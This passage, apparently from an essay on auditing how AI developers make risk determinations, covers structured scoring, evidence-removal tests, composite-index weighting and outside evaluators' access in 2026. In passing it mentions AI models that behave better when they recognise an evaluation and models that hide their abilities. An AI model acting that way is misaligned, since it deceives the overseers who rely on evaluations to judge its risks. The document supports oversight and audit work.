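A good model is the "mediating assessments protocol", which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony set out for business decisions in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. It grew out of research on job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, found that interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted their success poorly. When he had interviewers score six traits separately, a simple average of the scores predicted success better. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average worked best.

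Under the protocol, the decision-makers choose a handful of key assessments in advance, people make each assessment independently and from facts, and nobody discusses the overall decision until they have all the scores. When a company considers buying a competitor, for example, the team rates how strongly each chapter of its report counts for or against the deal, regardless of the chapter's importance. The board reviews the ratings one by one and only then debates the purchase.

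At an AI developer, the biology testers would score the biology results and someone else would score the staff survey, without seeing each other's scores. The auditor would keep dated copies of the scores and later compare them with the published findings. If ten scores changed after the discussion and nine moved towards the final conclusion, that would be suspicious, because nine or more would move that way by chance only about 1% of the time. But honest corrections also tend to move towards the conclusion when it is right, so staff should record the reason for each change and any new fact behind it.

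Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the assessments explicit weights, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and the factors may interact. Dawes, by contrast, argues for stating weights openly. Kahneman and colleagues do recommend identifying "make-or-break" factors and evaluating them first, which may be more useful to an auditor than weights. If a developer names those factors in advance, it has predicted what will be decisive, and the auditor can check that prediction against the record.

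Their evidence comes mostly from hiring. Their main business example is a venture capital firm whose members thought the protocol had improved several investments, but measuring the effect would take years. The firm also scored each start-up by comparing it with others it had seen. That makes scores more consistent, but an AI developer would also need an absolute scale, because a model could rank in the middle of twenty recent models and still be dangerous if most of them were.

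### Taking evidence away

Another test is to give a separate team all the evidence except one item and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. METR came close to doing this in its review of the Opus 4.6 research argument, when it considered what it would have concluded from Anthropic's original evidence alone.

Removing a finding is different from reversing it. A team without any biology results may decide that it can't rule out the danger, and some frameworks then require stronger protections. The team would be reacting to the lack of results. The auditor should therefore ask what result would have satisfied the team.

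Redundancy can also hide a decisive item. If two tests largely repeat each other, the team's conclusion might change only when both are removed. Ten items make 45 pairs, which is too many to try, so it's more practical to remove groups of items that depend on the same source or assumption, such as everything based on staff opinion or everything that assumes the model performed as well as it could.

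These results are hard to interpret without knowing how often teams disagree when they see the same evidence. Kahneman and colleagues report that in company "noise audits", where several supposedly interchangeable professionals judge the same case, their judgments often differ by 50% or more. Suppose each team independently has a 10% chance of deciding that a certain model has crossed a threshold. Two teams with identical evidence will then disagree 18% of the time. At least two teams, and preferably several more, should therefore judge the complete evidence first. If they disagree, the developer's answer depends partly on which team it asked.

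### When a developer adds up scores

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give their factors numerical weights, but a regulator or another developer might. An auditor could then use methods from research on composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score, as university rankings do.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured the importance of factor *x<sub>i</sub>* in a total *y* as

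$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The fraction is the share of variation in the total that one could predict from that factor alone. Unlike the effective-weight formula for uncorrelated factors, it also works when factors are correlated or have a curved relationship with the total. An outsider can calculate it from a table of scores alone.

In one of their examples, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, and all three scores have the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Publications then predict 23% of the variation in the total, while teaching and administration predict 66% each. (These add up to more than 100% because the last two overlap.) In a safety index with two similar hacking tests and one deception test, hacking would likewise count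 far more than the equal weights suggest.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in real rankings.

| Index | Declared weights | Influence on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | 20% for the ratio of teachers to students | 9%, after scaling all the shares to add up to 100% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11% to 33% for four factors | About equal for all four |
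| Sustainable Society Index | The same for two of its five parts | About two-thirds for one, under a tenth for the other |

The four factors in the Human Development Index were so closely correlated that their weights were "little more than cosmetic". The two parts of the Sustainable Society Index differed so much because some of its parts were negatively correlated.

Changing the weights often can't give each factor its declared relative importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights needed to do this in five of the indices, and in four of them at least one weight had to be negative. In a risk index, a negative weight on a test would mean that a more alarming result lowered the total.

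*Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes an algebraic method that can give standardised factors any intended shares of the variation. It could help a developer that wants five factors to count equally, but even balanced shares can hide one extreme result. It would usually be safer to merge overlapping tests, look for a different kind of evidence and keep a separate trigger for extreme results.

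### Finding the cause and the remedy

Once an audit finds that a few factors predict the decisions, the sealed scores and invented files can help to explain why.

| Cause | What happens to the sealed scores | What happens with the invented files | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | They may point different ways, but the written trigger settles the outcome | Decisions follow the trigger, even when everything else points the other way | Debate whether the trigger is right, and say openly that it decides |
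| Redundancy | They agree, though different people gave them | Staff may respond to several factors once these vary separately | Count the overlapping factors as one and look for different evidence |
| Shortcuts | They disagree, and the minor ones have no effect | Some factors have no effect, though no rule excludes them | Require a score on every factor before the overall decision, and a reason for setting one aside |
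| Stampeding | They disagree at first but agree in the final record | Staff score the same item differently when the rest of the file changes | Keep the scorers separate, and publish the sealed scores beside the final ones |

These causes can occur together. A team that has seen two tests agree for years may stop reading one of them. In the invented files, this will look like a shortcut, although the cause was redundancy. Skipping the test does little harm until a model does well on one and badly on the other, so an automatic warning whenever the two disagree would help that team more than a rule that everyone must read both.

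If no plausible result on a neglected factor could change the outcome, the developer could remove it from the list or label it as background instead of giving it more weight. Readers would then no longer mistake the list for evidence of a broader assessment. The research on simple rules gives little reason to think that using more factors always improves a decision.

Some changes to a score that look like stampeding are good reasoning. A low score on a weapons test should worry people more after they learn that the model hides its abilities. Assessors should therefore score each result twice, first by itself and then in light of the other findings, and explain any difference.

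To confirm collapse by design, the auditor needs files in which the trigger is met but the other evidence looks safe, because a company may follow its trigger only when the other evidence agrees. If staff explain the trigger away in those files, the written rule doesn't determine the outcome.

### Gaming the audit

A developer that knew how an audit worked could try to look more balanced than it is. It could split one reassuring finding into four factors so its decisions seem to have broader support. To prevent this, the auditor should draw up the list of factors from the framework and the evidence. A developer could also seal several sets of scores and reveal only the most convenient one, unless the auditor numbers every set on receipt.

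A decision that leaders have already made informally is harder to deal with. If everyone knows that the company wants to release a model on Thursday, scores sealed on Tuesday aren't independent. The auditor can ask each scorer, before they start, what outcome they expect. If nearly all of them give the same answer and name the same senior person as the reason, the sealed scores won't be much use.

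Staff who assess invented files know that they are being tested, so they may give every listed factor some weight because they are supposed to. An AI model may similarly behave better when it recognises an evaluation. Disguising the files as real has limited effect, because staff at a developer know which models it has.

The auditor can at least avoid revealing which factor is under study. In the reversal test, different people can read the two versions of a file so nobody sees what changed, though this takes more participants. Disguised files about older models, with a few results altered, may feel more real than entirely invented ones.

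The best check is to predict the developer's next real determination from the results for the files, and to record the prediction before the developer decides. A single success would prove little if most models receive the same determination. Repeated failures would suggest that the staff had treated the files differently from real cases.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to auditing past decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Moving the records to an evaluator's computers adds a risk of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Coders could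 avoid that risk by working on the developer's machines.

An auditor who keeps the underlying documents private should still publish more than the conclusion. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The auditor could publish the coding instructions, the yes/no codes, the program that searched for rules, and how closely the coders agreed. Readers could then repeat the search and see how fragile the answer was, but they would have to trust the codes. Invented files needn't contain any secrets, so the auditor could publish all of them.

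### What evaluators could see in 2026

Outside evaluators got much more access to frontier developers during 2026, though on terms that varied from one project to the next.

From mid-February to mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact information about themselves, and any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out.

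METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. It was slow to contest redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An audit of decisive factors would be especially weakened if a company could withdraw without public notice, because the companies with the most embarrassing results would have the most reason to leave.

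METR saw some of the records that an audit would need when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. In March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted sabotage report and other materials. In its May review of automated research, METR notes that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report for their October misalignment review. They had started before Anthropic changed its terms, and they expected later reviews to work differently.

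Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published in September, describes new terms under which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, follow decisions about building and releasing models, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. In October it announced similar access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

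METR's eleven-week investigation of research acceleration shows both the value and the limits of this access. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power used for training, staffing figures and employee surveys. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

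METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. An auditor would need at least the same right, so that if the decisive factor were secret, the auditor could tell readers it was missing from the public account without naming it.

An auditor with access to dated records and staff could code past decisions. To collect sealed scores, the auditor has to be there before the decision is made and the risk report is finished, and the developer has to change the order in which its staff score and discuss the evidence.

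Using the invented files requires only the decision-makers' time, not access to a model or confidential documents, so an auditor could give the same files to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and ask each to apply its own framework. If one company put twelve of the sixteen models over its threshold and another put only four over, the models couldn't explain the difference.
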